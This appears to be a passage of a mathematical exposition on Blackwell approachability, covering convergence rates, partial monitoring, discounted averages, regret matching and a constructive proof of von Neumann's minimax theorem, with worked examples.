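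The average payoff converges faster in this game because the worst case in the general bound cannot occur. That bound allows for payoffs that are perpendicular to x_t − π and still far from S. In the plane, however, a payoff perpendicular to this direction lies on the diagonal and adds no error. The same reasoning applies whenever a single number measures the error, such as when S is a hyperplane, a halfspace or an interval. In the earlier game with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0) and the target {1.2}, the learner plays top when the average is below 1.2 and bottom when it is above, and the distance after t rounds is at most 1.8/t.

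Perchet and Mannor (2013), in *Approachability, fast and slow*, characterise the possible rates in general and show that the rate 1/t depends on both the shape of S and the game, without any restriction on the opponent. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) proves a rate of (log t)/t for Blackwell's strategy when S has a smooth boundary. On such a set the direction of λ changes only slightly between late rounds, whereas near a corner it can change a lot.

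Rigollet and Forrow give another strategy for approaching the diagonal, in which the learner copies the opponent's previous action. All but two terms of e_t then cancel, leaving the learner's first action minus the opponent's latest one. This also gives the rate 1/t, but the learner has to see the opponent's actions. Against the opponent in the table, this rule and Blackwell's agree in the first three rounds. Against an opponent who always plays 1/2, the copying learner plays 1/2 from the second round on, while Blackwell's rule soon alternates between 0 and 1.

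### When the players draw their actions

So far, each round's payoff was the expected payoff f(p,q). In actual play, the learner draws an action from p and the opponent draws one from q, so a single payoff can land outside the halfspace that the learner forces. But the opponent must choose q before seeing the learner's draw. Given everything up to round t, the learner knows x_t and π, and the expected value of ⟨x_t − π, g − π⟩ over the next round's draws is at most zero. The recursion therefore holds for expected squared distances, and the expected value of d²_t is at most D²/t.

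This controls the distance at any one round. To control all later rounds at once, Perchet adds to d²_t the expected sum of the future error terms ‖g − π‖²/(s + 1)². The result is a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given the past, is never larger than its current value. Doob's inequality limits the chance that a nonnegative supermartingale ever rises above a given level, so the probability that the average is at distance η or more in at least one round from n on is at most 2D²/(η²n).

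The learner can also record the expected payoff of its mixed action p against the opponent's drawn action, instead of the payoff it received. The recorded average then satisfies d_t ≤ D/√t with certainty. It differs from the true average by an average of bounded errors, each with mean zero given the past, and this difference is rarely large. For convex sets and payoffs of length at most R, Perchet shows that the probability that the distance exceeds 2R/√m by at least η in some round m ≥ n is at most 4exp(−η²n/(32R²)). For R = 1 and η = 0.1, this bound is worse than the first after 10,000 rounds (0.18 against 0.08) but much smaller after 100,000 rounds (about 10⁻¹³ against 0.008).

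Draws can slow convergence. In the earlier game, the payoff is 1 if the players' choices agree and 0 if they differ, and the learner wants an average of at most 1/2. If the learner mixes equally, the expected payoff is 1/2 and the distance is zero in every round. But the drawn payoffs are coin tosses, and their average after t rounds has standard deviation 1/(2√t). Perchet uses coin tosses of this kind, with a single point as the target, to show that the rate 1/√t cannot be improved in general. In the diagonal game the learner never has to mix, and the rate remains 1/t even if the opponent draws its actions.

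### When the distance does not shrink

With expected payoffs, t·d²_t never exceeds D², so a learner who plots it can see when something is wrong. The several possible causes produce different curves.

**No forcing action.** If S is not approachable, the smallest v in step 4 is larger than c for some λ. In the earlier example, the learner's two actions yield (0, 1) and (1, 0) whatever the opponent does, and S consists of the points with no positive coordinate. If the first payoff is (0, 1), the strategy makes the second (1, 0), and the average is then (1/2, 1/2). This gives λ = (1/2, 1/2) and c = 0, but ⟨λ,g⟩ = 1/2 for every action, so the smallest v is 1/2. The distances from the average payoff to S begin 1, 0.707, 0.745, 0.707 and level off at 0.707, which is the unavoidable distance. Perchet shows that, in general, the expected distance exceeds the unavoidable one by at most a term of order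 1/√t.

A careless opponent may let the average reach S even when a better opponent could keep it out, so the curve alone does not show whether S is approachable. The linear program determines this. If v is larger than c, the opponent's optimal mixed action in the same scalar game is a q against which no mixed action of the learner gives an expected payoff in S.

If the program reverses the normal and uses λ = π − x_t, the learner pushes the average away from S. In the diagonal game the rule becomes "play 1 if your average exceeds the opponent's, otherwise 0". A learner who opens with 0 against an opponent who always plays 1 then plays 0 forever. The distance from S stays at 0.707, and t·d²_t grows by 1/2 in every round. A separate check after each round that ⟨x_t − π, g − π⟩ ≤ 0 catches this error.

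An off-by-one error in the average does much less harm. If the learner divides the sum of t − 1 payoffs by t, the average shrinks by the factor (t − 1)/t. This doesn't change the halfspace if S is a cone. For other sets it causes errors of order 1/t in step 4, but the rate is still 1/√t.

**Unbounded payoffs.** If the payoff in round s can have size s^a, the bound for cones gives a distance of order t^(a − 1/2), which goes to zero only if a is below 1/2. Perchet gives a more general sufficient condition, that the sum of the expected squared payoff sizes, each divided by the square of its round number, converges at a rate that does not depend on the opponent. Perchet's result generalises Kolmogorov's strong law of large numbers, which has the same condition.

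The strategy can fail in the diagonal game when the stakes grow. Let the payoff in round s be (sp, sq). The forcing actions remain 0 and 1, but if the learner plays 0, 1, 0, 1, … against 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the distances are 0.707, 0.354, 0.471, 0.354, 0.424, 0.354. They rise in every odd round after the first and never fall below 0.354, because each new payoff is large enough to undo the corrections of earlier rounds.

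### What the learner has to observe

The learner needs either the payoff of each round or enough information to work it out. In Katz's model, a learner who sees the opponent's actions but does not remember its own can still run the strategy. Because its rule is fixed, it can reconstruct the mixed action it used in each past round from the opponent's actions, and it records the expected payoffs of those mixed actions.

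A learner who sees neither payoffs nor opponent actions cannot compute the distance curve either. Suppose that in the diagonal game the learner plays 1/2 in every round and assumes that the opponent does the same. It then calculates a distance of zero, but if the opponent always plays 1, the true distance is 0.354.

Many problems lie between these extremes. In *partial monitoring*, the learner receives a signal whose distribution depends on both players' actions. One example is a learner who sends messages through a congested network and sees only the number of lost packets (Kwon and Perchet, 2017, *Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring*). A mixed action q of the opponent determines one distribution of signals for each action of the learner, and the list of these distributions is the *flag* of q. The learner cannot distinguish two mixed actions with the same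 flag. A closed convex set S is therefore approachable exactly when, for every flag, the learner has a mixed action p such that f(p,q) is in S for every q with that flag.

The halfspace condition is then no longer sufficient. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* proves that a closed convex set can fail to be approachable even though every halfspace that contains it is approachable. This happens in the diagonal game if the learner sees nothing. All of the opponent's actions have the same flag, and no p puts (p,q) on the diagonal for every q, so the diagonal is not approachable. Yet every halfspace that contains it is approachable, because the learner can repeat a forcing action. Without seeing the average payoff, the learner does not know which forcing action to play.

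For targets with finitely many flat sides, Kwon and Perchet replace each unseen payoff by a worst case. They write the target as the set of vectors with no positive entry, which may require more dimensions. Each coordinate of the worst-case payoff is the largest value compatible with the flag, which reduces the problem to an auxiliary game with full information. The distance to the target falls like t^(−1/2) if the signal depends only on the opponent's action, and like t^(−1/3) in general. Neither rate can be improved without further assumptions.

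A rough calculation explains the exponent 1/3. The learner may have to play a bad action to get an informative signal. If it does so in a fraction γ of the rounds, the average payoff changes by order γ, while the estimates from γt signals have errors of order 1/√(γt). These are of the same order when γ = t^(−1/3).

### Weighted and discounted averages

Some applications give rounds different weights w_1, w_2 and so on. If the weights do not depend on the players' actions, the learner can apply the same strategy to the weighted average, and the recursion gives

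d_t ≤ D √(w_1² + … + w_t²)/(w_1 + … + w_t).

For weights s^α, this bound is of order 1/√t if α is above −1/2. If α lies between −1 and −1/2, the early rounds keep more influence, so the bound falls only like t^(−(1 + α)). In the game with growing stakes, the distance goes to zero again if the total payoff is divided by the sum of the stakes instead of the number of rounds. If the weight depends on the players' actions, for example because some rounds last longer, the learner can add the weight to the payoff as an extra coordinate. Kwon and Perchet replace the payoff g by (wg, w) and the target by the set of pairs (z, w) with z/w in S. This set is a convex cone if S is convex, so the standard theory applies.

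Discounting gives round s the weight β^(s − 1) for some β below 1, so the early rounds count most. The square root in the bound then tends to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) instead of zero, which is about 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99. The distance itself can also level off above zero. In the diagonal game, if the learner opens with 0 and the opponent always plays 1, no later round can offset the first, and the distance tends to (1 − β)/√2.

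*Approachability with Discounting* (Carmona and Sabourian, 2021) therefore requires the average to come within any given ε of S only when β is close enough to 1 and the game is long enough. Under this definition, a closed convex set is approachable with discounting exactly when it is approachable in Blackwell's sense. The proof applies the minimax theorem once, to a scalar game in which the learner chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game to minimise the expected distance. It shows that a good strategy exists but gives no rule for playing it, whereas Blackwell's strategy applied to the discounted average does give one.

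Using only the most recent payoffs can cause a different problem. Perchet describes an example by Zapechelnyuk in which the learner projects the average of the last M payoffs. Top yields (0, −1) against left and (0, 1) against right, bottom yields (1, 0) against left and (−1, 0) against right, and the target is the set of points with no positive coordinate. For large M, the opponent can make the play cycle through four blocks of about M/2 rounds each: top and left, top and right, bottom and right, bottom and left. At the end of the third block, the average of the last M payoffs is close to (−1/2, 1/2), which is 1/2 away from the target. The proof of the rate does not apply because each round adds a new payoff to the average and drops an old one, and the learner controls only the new one. The average over all rounds still converges to the target here, since the four payoffs sum to zero.

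Lehrer and Solan avoid the cycle by restarting Blackwell's strategy after every block of M rounds. The average of each block is within a distance of order 1/√M of S, and because S is convex, the overall average is also within that distance.

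## Writing regret as a vector payoff and recovering the minimax theorem

Blackwell's strategy is also useful in games where the payoff is a single number, because the learner can choose which vector to track. One useful choice is the vector of the learner's regrets, with an entry for each action it could have played instead. Steering the average of this vector gives a simple learning rule, which leads to a proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem that does not assume the theorem.

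### External regret

Suppose the learner has N actions. In round t it chooses a mixed action p_t, and the opponent, who may know p_t, chooses q_t. Let ℓ_t be the list of payoffs that the learner's N actions earn against q_t. The learner receives the expected payoff ⟨ℓ_t,p_t⟩ and then sees all of ℓ_t, including the payoffs of actions it did not play. Its regret for action k after T rounds is how much more it would have earned by playing k every time:

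R_T(k) = (ℓ_1(k) − ⟨ℓ_1,p_1⟩) + … + (ℓ_T(k) − ⟨ℓ_T,p_T⟩).

The external regret is the largest of these N numbers. The comparison holds the opponent's choices fixed, so it does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to a learner who always played k.

In a matrix game, ℓ_t(k) is f(k,q_t). Because f is linear in q, the average of f(k,q_t) over the rounds is f(k,q̄), where q̄ is the average of the opponent's mixed actions. The average external regret is therefore the best payoff available against q̄ minus the learner's average payoff. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) call a strategy *Hannan-consistent* if it guarantees that no average regret stays positive in the long run, whatever the other players do.

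Low regret is a more demanding goal than earning the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, and a learner who plays each action with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average against any opponent. But if the opponent always plays rock, this learner's regret for paper grows by 1 per round on average. To have low regret, the learner must play paper in almost every round. Low regret also guarantees nearly the value v. The best payoff against any q̄ is at least v, so a learner whose average regret is at most ε earns at least v − ε on average.

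Playing the action with the largest regret so far, a rule game theorists call fictitious play, can fail. Hart and Mas-Colell show this with a game in which the learner earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice between two actions and 0 otherwise. An opponent who can predict the learner's choice picks the other action every time, so the learner earns nothing, while always playing one of the two actions would have earned at least 1/2 per round on average. Any rule without randomness fails in the same way against an opponent who knows it.

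### Regrets as a vector payoff

The external regret is not itself a sum of one-round payoffs, because the action that looks best in hindsight can change as play goes on. The regret for each fixed action is such a sum. Farina (2021), in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*, therefore defines the vector payoff

f(p,ℓ) = ℓ − ⟨ℓ,p⟩1,

where 1 is the vector whose entries are all 1. Coordinate k is the payoff of action k minus the learner's expected payoff, so it is the regret for action k added in that round. The average vector payoff after T rounds is the list of average regrets R_T(k)/T.

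The target set S is the non-positive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entry. Projecting a vector onto S replaces its positive entries with zero, so the distance from the average regret vector to S is the square root of the sum of its squared positive entries. This distance is at least as large as the largest entry, which is the average external regret. For example, average regrets of (1, 1/2, 0) give a distance of about 1.12 and an average external regret of 1. A learner who approaches S therefore has average external regret of at most zero in the limit.

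The response condition holds for this target because, if the learner knew ℓ, it could play an action with the largest payoff, and no coordinate of f(p,ℓ) would be positive. Blackwell's theorem then implies that S is approachable, but this argument does not show how to play without knowing ℓ.

### Blackwell and Hannan

In the 1950s, Blackwell and James Hannan each found a strategy whose average regret vanishes. Blackwell derived his from approachability in *Controlled random walks*, published in the *Proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians 1954* (1956). Hannan published his in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play* (1957). Both assumed that the learner knows the game and sees the opponent's choice after each round.

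Hannan's learner plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past play. Roth's *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* describes a modern relative of it, in which the learner adds random noise to each action's past total and plays the action with the best result. The noise matters because without it the rule is fictitious play. Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, a thesis from Hannan's department, states that the average regret of Hannan's strategies is of order 1/√T, uniformly over all sequences of opponent play.

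Blackwell's paper came out first, but Hannan remembered having had the result first. In a 2008 interview, published as *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalled telling Blackwell about the finished work without having noticed that approachability applied to it. By this account, Blackwell saw the connection later and added it to the printed paper. Hannan had also heard, from someone whose name he had forgotten, that Blackwell had acknowledged Hannan's priority. These are memories from half a century later, and the dates leave little time, since Hannan did this work after joining Michigan State University in the fall of 1953 and Blackwell gave his talk a year later. Blackwell may have added the result between the talk and its printing.

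Few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of the 1957 paper. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute this partly to its cryptic style. Researchers rediscovered such strategies in the 1990s, for instance in a 1993 rule by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra for choosing among forecasters. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi think the term "Hannan consistency" may have first appeared in Hart and Mas-Colell's paper.

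### Regret matching

Blackwell's strategy leads directly to *regret matching*, a simple rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published and named in 2000. Let R be the list of total regrets so far, and let λ = [R]₊ be R with every negative entry replaced by zero. If λ = 0, no regret is positive, so the average is in S and the learner may play anything.

Otherwise, the learner needs a forcing action for the halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ 0. The normal that Blackwell's strategy prescribes is the average minus its projection, which is λ divided by the number of rounds, and this factor does not change the halfspace. The constant is zero because the projection has nonzero entries only where λ has zeros. Writing Λ for the sum of the entries of λ, we get

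⟨λ, f(p,ℓ)⟩ = ⟨λ,ℓ⟩ − Λ⟨ℓ,p⟩ = Λ⟨ℓ, λ/Λ − p⟩.

The entries of λ/Λ are nonnegative and add up to 1, so λ/Λ is a mixed action. If the learner plays p = λ/Λ, the right-hand side is zero for every ℓ. So the forcing action gives each action a probability proportional to its positive regret, and actions with negative or zero regret get probability zero.

If ℓ can be any list of numbers between 0 and 1, no other action works, because for any other p the opponent can choose a payoff of 1 for the actions that p plays less often than λ/Λ does and 0 for the rest, which makes the scalar payoff positive. A particular game may have other forcing actions. For example, an action that is always at least as good as all the others is a forcing action for every λ with nonnegative entries. But regret matching does not require the learner to know the game, only the payoffs of each past round.

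Kroer explains the zero in another way. Let B be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ℓ(i) − ℓ(j), the regret for action i when the learner plays j. Then f(p,ℓ) = Bp. Swapping i and j changes the sign of the entry, so in ⟨λ,Bλ⟩ the term for (i, j) cancels the term for (j, i), and the sum is zero. For example, if the learner plays rock and paper in proportion to their weights in λ, the regret for rock from playing paper offsets the regret for paper from playing rock.

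Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the new mixture is a better reply to the opponent's past frequencies, meaning it would have earned more against them than the learner's average payoff. This holds whenever some regret is positive, because then ⟨λ,R⟩ > 0. Fictitious play instead always picks a best reply.

### The rate

The general theory already gives a bound, but the proof is short enough to write out, which will be useful when we ask what it assumes. Suppose payoffs lie in [0,1], and let g be the vector payoff of the next round. For each action, the new positive regret is at most the size of λ + g in that coordinate, so

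‖[R + g]₊‖² ≤ ‖λ + g‖² = ‖λ‖² + 2⟨λ,g⟩ + ‖g‖² = ‖λ‖² + ‖g‖².

The middle term vanishes because the learner plays λ/Λ, or because λ = 0. Each entry of g is a difference of two numbers in [0,1], so ‖g‖² is at most N. After T rounds, then, the sum of the squared positive regrets is at most TN, and no regret is larger than √(TN). Dividing by T gives

average external regret ≤ √(N/T).

With 3 actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017. If the payoffs lie in an interval of width w, the bound becomes w√(N/T). The learner does not need to know T in advance, and the rule has no parameter to tune. Other rules have bounds that grow more slowly with N. Regret matching+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after each round, often does better in practice.

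If the learner draws a single action from p_t and measures regret against the payoff it received, the expected squared distance from S after T rounds is still at most N/T, by the same argument as in the general theory.

### Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors

The actions are ordered rock, paper, scissors. The learner starts with zero regret for each action and plays (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the opponent plays rock. The three actions would have earned 0, 1 and −1, and the learner's expected payoff is 0, so the regrets are (0, 1, −1).

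Only paper has positive regret, so the learner plays paper. If the opponent now plays scissors, rock, paper and scissors would have earned 1, −1 and 0, and the learner gets −1. This round adds (2, 0, 1) to the regrets. Paper is the only action with positive weight in λ, and its added regret is zero, as the forcing action ensures. The totals are now (2, 1, 0), and the next mixture is (2/3, 1/3, 0).

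Here is what the third round adds to the regrets under this mixture, with λ = (2, 1, 0):

| Opponent plays | Learner's expected payoff | Added regrets | Scalar payoff ⟨λ,g⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/3 | (−1/3, 2/3, −4/3) | −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 |
| Paper | −2/3 | (−1/3, 2/3, 5/3) | −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | (2/3, −4/3, −1/3) | 4/3 − 4/3 = 0 |

The opponent can still increase the regret for a single action. Playing paper, for example, adds 5/3 to the regret for scissors, but the opponent cannot increase the weighted total of the regrets for rock and paper. Against the opponent's first two choices, the learner earned −1/2 per round. The mixture would have earned 1/3 per round, and always playing rock would have earned 1/2.

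### A constructive proof of the minimax theorem

Now take any matrix game with payoffs in [0,1], and let

V₁ = max over p of min over q of f(p,q) and V₂ = min over q of max over p of f(p,q).

V₁ is at most V₂ because the learner does at least as well by moving second. The minimax theorem is the equality V₁ = V₂.

To prove this, let the learner run regret matching for T rounds. In each round, let the opponent look at p_t and choose the column q_t that gives the learner the least. Let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the players' mixed actions, u the learner's average payoff and ε its average external regret. Then

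u ≤ min over q of f(p̄,q) ≤ V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ max over p of f(p,q̄) = u + ε.

The chain starts with u because, for any fixed q, f(p̄,q) is the average of the numbers f(p_t,q), each of which is at least f(p_t,q_t) by the opponent's choice of q_t. The mixed action p̄ cannot guarantee the learner more than V₁, the most that any mixed action guarantees, and q̄ cannot hold the learner below V₂. The final equality is the definition of average external regret.

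So V₂ − V₁ ≤ ε ≤ √(N/T). Since V₁ and V₂ do not depend on T, and T can be as large as we like, they are equal.

The chain also shows that, with v = V₁ = V₂, the learner's average strategy p̄ guarantees at least v − √(N/T), and the opponent's average strategy q̄ holds the learner to at most v + √(N/T). If the learner has three actions, both guarantees are within 0.01 of v after 30,000 rounds, however many actions the opponent has.

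The game from the first section has rows (3, 0) and (1, 4) and value 2. In round 1, both columns give the learner an expected payoff of 2, and the opponent picks left.

| Round | Learner plays top, bottom | Opponent's reply | Learner's payoff | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | left | 2 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | 1, 0 | right | 0 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | 1/4, 3/4 | left | 3/2 | (5/2, 5/2) |

The learner's average payoff is 7/6 and its average regret is 5/6. Its average mixture plays top with probability 7/12, which guarantees 5/3. The opponent has played left in two of the three rounds, which holds the learner to exactly 2. The chain is therefore 1.17 ≤ 1.67 ≤ 2 ≤ 2 ≤ 2, which would place the value between 1.67 and 2 even if we did not know it. The opponent's average mixture q̄ is already optimal only by coincidence. If the opponent breaks the next tie by playing left again, q̄ will allow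 the learner 2.25.

The guarantee is for the averages and not for the latest mixtures. In round 2 the learner plays top with certainty, which guarantees nothing.

Roth credits Freund and Schapire (1996) with the idea of using a no-regret learner to prove the minimax theorem. He proves a version in which the players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets, and the payoffs are concave in one player's choice, convex in the other's, and do not change too abruptly. The argument is the same, but a learning rule for convex sets replaces regret matching.

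Both players can run regret matching, each on its own payoffs, so the opponent does not have to compute best replies. If the learner's average regret is ε₁ and the opponent's is ε₂, the best payoff against q̄ is u + ε₁ and the worst payoff p̄ can get is u − ε₂. The value lies between these two numbers, so each average strategy is within ε₁ + ε₂ of optimal. Roth states this as a bound of 2ε when both regrets are at most ε.

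This solves small games more slowly than linear programming, because each additional digit of accuracy guaranteed by the bound takes a hundred times as many rounds. But each round needs only the payoffs of each player's actions against the other's current mixture. Farina counts regret matching and its variants among the most practical algorithms for learning in games.

### Why the proof is not circular

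The proof is not circular, because it constructs the learner's strategy without the minimax theorem and never exchanges a maximum and a minimum. It uses only the formula λ/Λ, the calculation showing that the scalar payoff is zero, the expansion of a square, the linearity of f in each player's mixed action, and compactness, which ensures that the maxima and minima in V₁ and V₂ exist.

A proof of the minimax theorem from Blackwell's theorem can easily be circular. Suppose that for every q the learner has a response that earns at least c. Then the half-line [c, ∞) satisfies the response condition, so it is approachable, and a single mixed action earns at least c against every q. This is the minimax theorem, but the proof that the response condition implies approachability already uses that theorem.

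The same circularity arises with regrets if we use the response condition to show that a no-regret strategy exists, and then use that strategy to prove the minimax theorem. The formula λ/Λ avoids this because it lets us verify the halfspace condition directly.

In *Playing games with Hannan, Von-Neumann, and Blackwell*, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) ask students to derive von Neumann's minimax theorem from Blackwell's theorem. They state Blackwell's theorem with the halfspace condition, so a solution is not circular if it verifies that condition directly, as the formula lets us do for regrets.

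Roth also goes in the opposite direction and derives a learning rule from the minimax theorem. The learner keeps track of the sum of exp(ηR(k)) over all actions k, for a small positive number η. This sum is large whenever some regret is large. In each round its growth is at most η² times the sum itself, plus a term linear in the learner's mixed action:

η Σ_k exp(ηR(k)) (ℓ(k) − ⟨ℓ,p⟩).

If the learner knew ℓ, it could play the best action and make every summand zero or negative. So by the minimax theorem, some p keeps the term at or below zero for every ℓ. A learner that plays such a p in each round has external regret at most 2√(T ln N) for a suitable η.

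Using this rule to prove the minimax theorem would be circular if the rule itself relied on that theorem. Roth removes the circularity by finding p explicitly, with probabilities proportional to exp(ηR(k)), and checking that the linear term is then exactly zero. The regret bound therefore no longer depends on the minimax theorem, and the rule can replace regret matching in the proof above.

Both formulas are instances of one fact, which Hart and Mas-Colell prove for regrets in general. For any λ with nonnegative entries summing to 1, the mixed action λ is a forcing action for the halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ 0. This works because the coordinates of the vector payoff correspond to the learner's own actions, so the learner can play the normal of the halfspace. When the coordinates correspond to something else, the learner has to compute the forcing action from λ. In swap regret, for example, each coordinate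 corresponds to a way of replacing actions by others.

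## Choosing the distance and the learning rule

Blackwell's strategy finds the halfspace to force in each round by projecting the average payoff onto the target set. Abernethy and colleagues proved that any good rule for online linear optimisation can be used to find the halfspace instead, and that any approachability strategy can be converted into such a rule. The learner can therefore choose both the learning rule and the distance to minimise, which can speed up convergence considerably.

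### A learning rule that picks the direction

In online linear optimisation, a rule picks a point x_t from a bounded convex set K in each round, then sees a vector ℓ_t and receives the payoff ⟨ℓ_t,x_t⟩. Its regret over T rounds is how much more the best single point of K, played in every round, would have earned. If K is the set of mixed actions, this is external regret. Every bounded K has a rule whose regret grows only like √T. One is online gradient ascent, which adds a small multiple of ℓ_t to x_t and projects the result onto K.

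Suppose first that the target S is a closed convex cone. Its polar cone S° is the set of all θ with ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ 0 for every z in S, so each θ in S° gives a halfspace ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ 0 that contains S. Let K be the set of vectors in S° of length at most 1. Round t then goes as follows:

1. The rule picks θ_t from K, based on the earlier vector payoffs g_1, …, g_{t−1}.
2. The learner plays a forcing action for the halfspace ⟨θ_t,z⟩ ≤ 0.
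3. The learner observes the vector payoff g_t and gives it to the rule as ℓ_t.

The forcing action keeps g_t inside the chosen halfspace, so the rule never has a positive gain. If the average payoff were far from S, some fixed θ would have a large total gain, and a rule with low regret would have nearly as much. The average payoff must therefore be close to S.

To make this precise, we need the fact that the distance from a point x to S is the largest value of ⟨θ,x⟩ over θ in K. Let π be the projection of x onto S. For any θ in K, ⟨θ,x⟩ = ⟨θ,π⟩ + ⟨θ,x − π⟩ ≤ ‖x − π‖, because ⟨θ,π⟩ ≤ 0 and θ has length at most 1. If x is outside S, then θ = (x − π)/‖x − π‖ gives equality. This θ lies in S° by the projection inequality, since ⟨x − π,π⟩ = 0 for a cone. Therefore

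T·d_T = max over θ in K of ⟨θ, g_1 + … + g_T⟩ = regret + ⟨θ_1,g_1⟩ + … + ⟨θ_T,g_T⟩ ≤ regret.

The approachability loss, T·d_T, is at most the regret of the rule. Farina (2021) proves the bound in this form in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*.

In the diagonal game, we can take the target to be the whole line through the origin and (1, 1), which is a cone. K then consists of the vectors s(1, −1)/√2 with s between −1 and 1, so the rule only has to choose the number s. Online gradient ascent starts at s = 0 and adds η(p − q)/√2 in each round, with step size η. If s is positive, the learner's average exceeds the opponent's and the forcing action is 0. If s is negative, the forcing action is 1. This is the rule we derived from Blackwell's strategy.

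### Targets that are not cones

Abernethy and colleagues turn any bounded convex target S into a cone by adding a coordinate. Each payoff z becomes (1, z), and the new target C is the set of all nonnegative multiples of points (1, s) with s in S. A direction (−c, λ) in the polar cone of C corresponds to the halfspace ⟨λ,z⟩ ≤ c, so the learning rule now chooses the constant c as well as the normal λ.

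The two distances differ by at most a constant factor. Let α(1, s) be the point of C nearest to (1, x), and let B be the length of the longest vector in S. Then

‖x − s‖ ≤ ‖x − αs‖ + |1 − α|‖s‖ ≤ √(1 + B²) · √(‖x − αs‖² + (1 − α)²).

The last square root is the distance from (1, x) to C, so the distance from x to S is at most √(1 + B²) times that distance. Abernethy and colleagues state the slightly larger factor 1 + B. In the earlier game with target {1.2}, an average payoff of 2 is 0.8 from the target, while (1, 2) is about 0.51 from the ray through (1, 1.2). The ratio is √(1 + 1.2²) ≈ 1.56, so the bound is attained.

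In *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, Shimkin avoids the extra coordinate. Let h(θ) be the maximum of ⟨θ,z⟩ over z in S. The distance from x to S is the maximum of ⟨θ,x⟩ − h(θ) over θ of length at most 1. The rule's payoff in each round is ⟨θ,g⟩ − h(θ), which is concave in θ instead of linear, but online gradient ascent still works. A forcing action for the halfspace ⟨θ,z⟩ ≤ h(θ) keeps this payoff at or below zero, and the rest of the proof is the same.

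### From an approachability strategy to a learning rule

For the converse, suppose we have an approachability strategy and want a rule with low regret on a bounded convex set K. When the learner picks x and the opponent picks ℓ, let the vector payoff be (−⟨ℓ,x⟩, ℓ). For any y in K, its inner product with (1, y) is

⟨ℓ,y⟩ − ⟨ℓ,x⟩,

which is the regret for y added in that round. Let S be the set of vectors whose inner product with (1, y) is at most zero for every y in K. If the average payoff is at distance d_T from S, the average regret for y is at most d_T·√(1 + ‖y‖²), so approaching S brings the regret per round down to zero.

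S is approachable. Its relevant halfspaces have normals that are multiples of (1, y), and the forcing action for each is y, since x = y makes the inner product zero for every ℓ. This extends the fact behind regret matching from mixed actions to any bounded convex set. The proof again does not use the minimax theorem.

### Blackwell's strategy as a special case

A common rule for online linear optimisation, *follow the regularised leader*, picks the θ that maximises

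⟨θ,G⟩ − ‖θ‖²/(2η),

where G is the sum of the past payoffs. The first term favours directions in which past payoffs lie far outside the halfspace, and the second keeps θ short. If θ may be any vector in S°, the maximiser is the projection of ηG onto S°. For a cone this equals ηG minus its projection onto S. After t rounds, θ is therefore ηt(x_t − π), which gives the same halfspace as Blackwell's λ = x_t − π.

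The step size η changes the length of θ but not the halfspace, so it has no effect on play. For this rule, the regret against any θ of length at most 1 is at most 1/(2η) + (η/2)(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²). Since play is the same for every η, we can choose the best η afterwards. This gives

d_T ≤ (1/T) √(‖g_1‖² + … + ‖g_T‖²),

the same bound for cones as before. Kwon (2021) proves in *Refined Approachability Algorithms and Application to Regret Minimization with Global Costs* that Blackwell's strategy belongs to this family of rules.

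### How the distance sets the speed

Regret matching has the bound √(N/T) because it controls the Euclidean distance, which combines all the positive regrets, but the external regret is only the largest of them. To control the largest regret instead, we only need to change K to the set of mixed actions. The largest value of ⟨θ,x⟩ over θ in K is then the largest coordinate of x, so the same proof bounds the average external regret directly.

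A good rule for this K is exponential weights, the rule from the previous section with probabilities proportional to exp(ηG(k)). If the entries of each payoff vector lie within an interval of width 1, its regret is at most √(T ln N/2) for η = √(8 ln N/T). The regrets added in one round are ℓ(k) − ⟨ℓ,p⟩, which satisfy this condition when the payoffs ℓ(k) are between 0 and 1. Therefore

average external regret ≤ √(ln N/(2T)).

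As with regret matching, the forcing action for θ is θ itself, so the learner simply plays the exponential weights. Here are the two bounds for T = 1,000,000 rounds:

| Number of actions N | Euclidean distance, √(N/T) | Largest coordinate, √(ln N/(2T)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0026 |

With a million actions, the first bound is no better than the trivial one, while the second is still small. Both are worst-case guarantees, so they do not show which rule does better on a particular problem.

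Perchet adapted exponential weights to approachability in 2015, and Shimkin's method allows any norm. Kwon goes further and allows K to be any compact convex set whose nonnegative multiples fill S°. The largest value of ⟨θ,x⟩ over K is then at most zero exactly when x is in S, so it measures how far x is from S even if it is not a distance in the usual sense. If h is the penalty that replaces ‖θ‖²/2, Kwon's bound on this measure is

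2M √(Δ/(κT)).

Here M bounds the size of the payoffs, Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of h on K, and κ measures how strongly h curves. The step size shrinks like 1/√t, so the learner does not need to know T in advance. For exponential weights with 1,000 actions and a million rounds, the bound is 0.0053 instead of 0.0019.

Kwon applies this to problems with global costs, where the cost depends on the totals over all rounds, such as dividing jobs among d machines to keep the largest total load small. For costs measured by an ℓ_p norm, Kwon obtains the first bounds with explicit dependence on p and d. For the largest load, the bound is of order √(ln d/T).

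### Payoffs with very many coordinates

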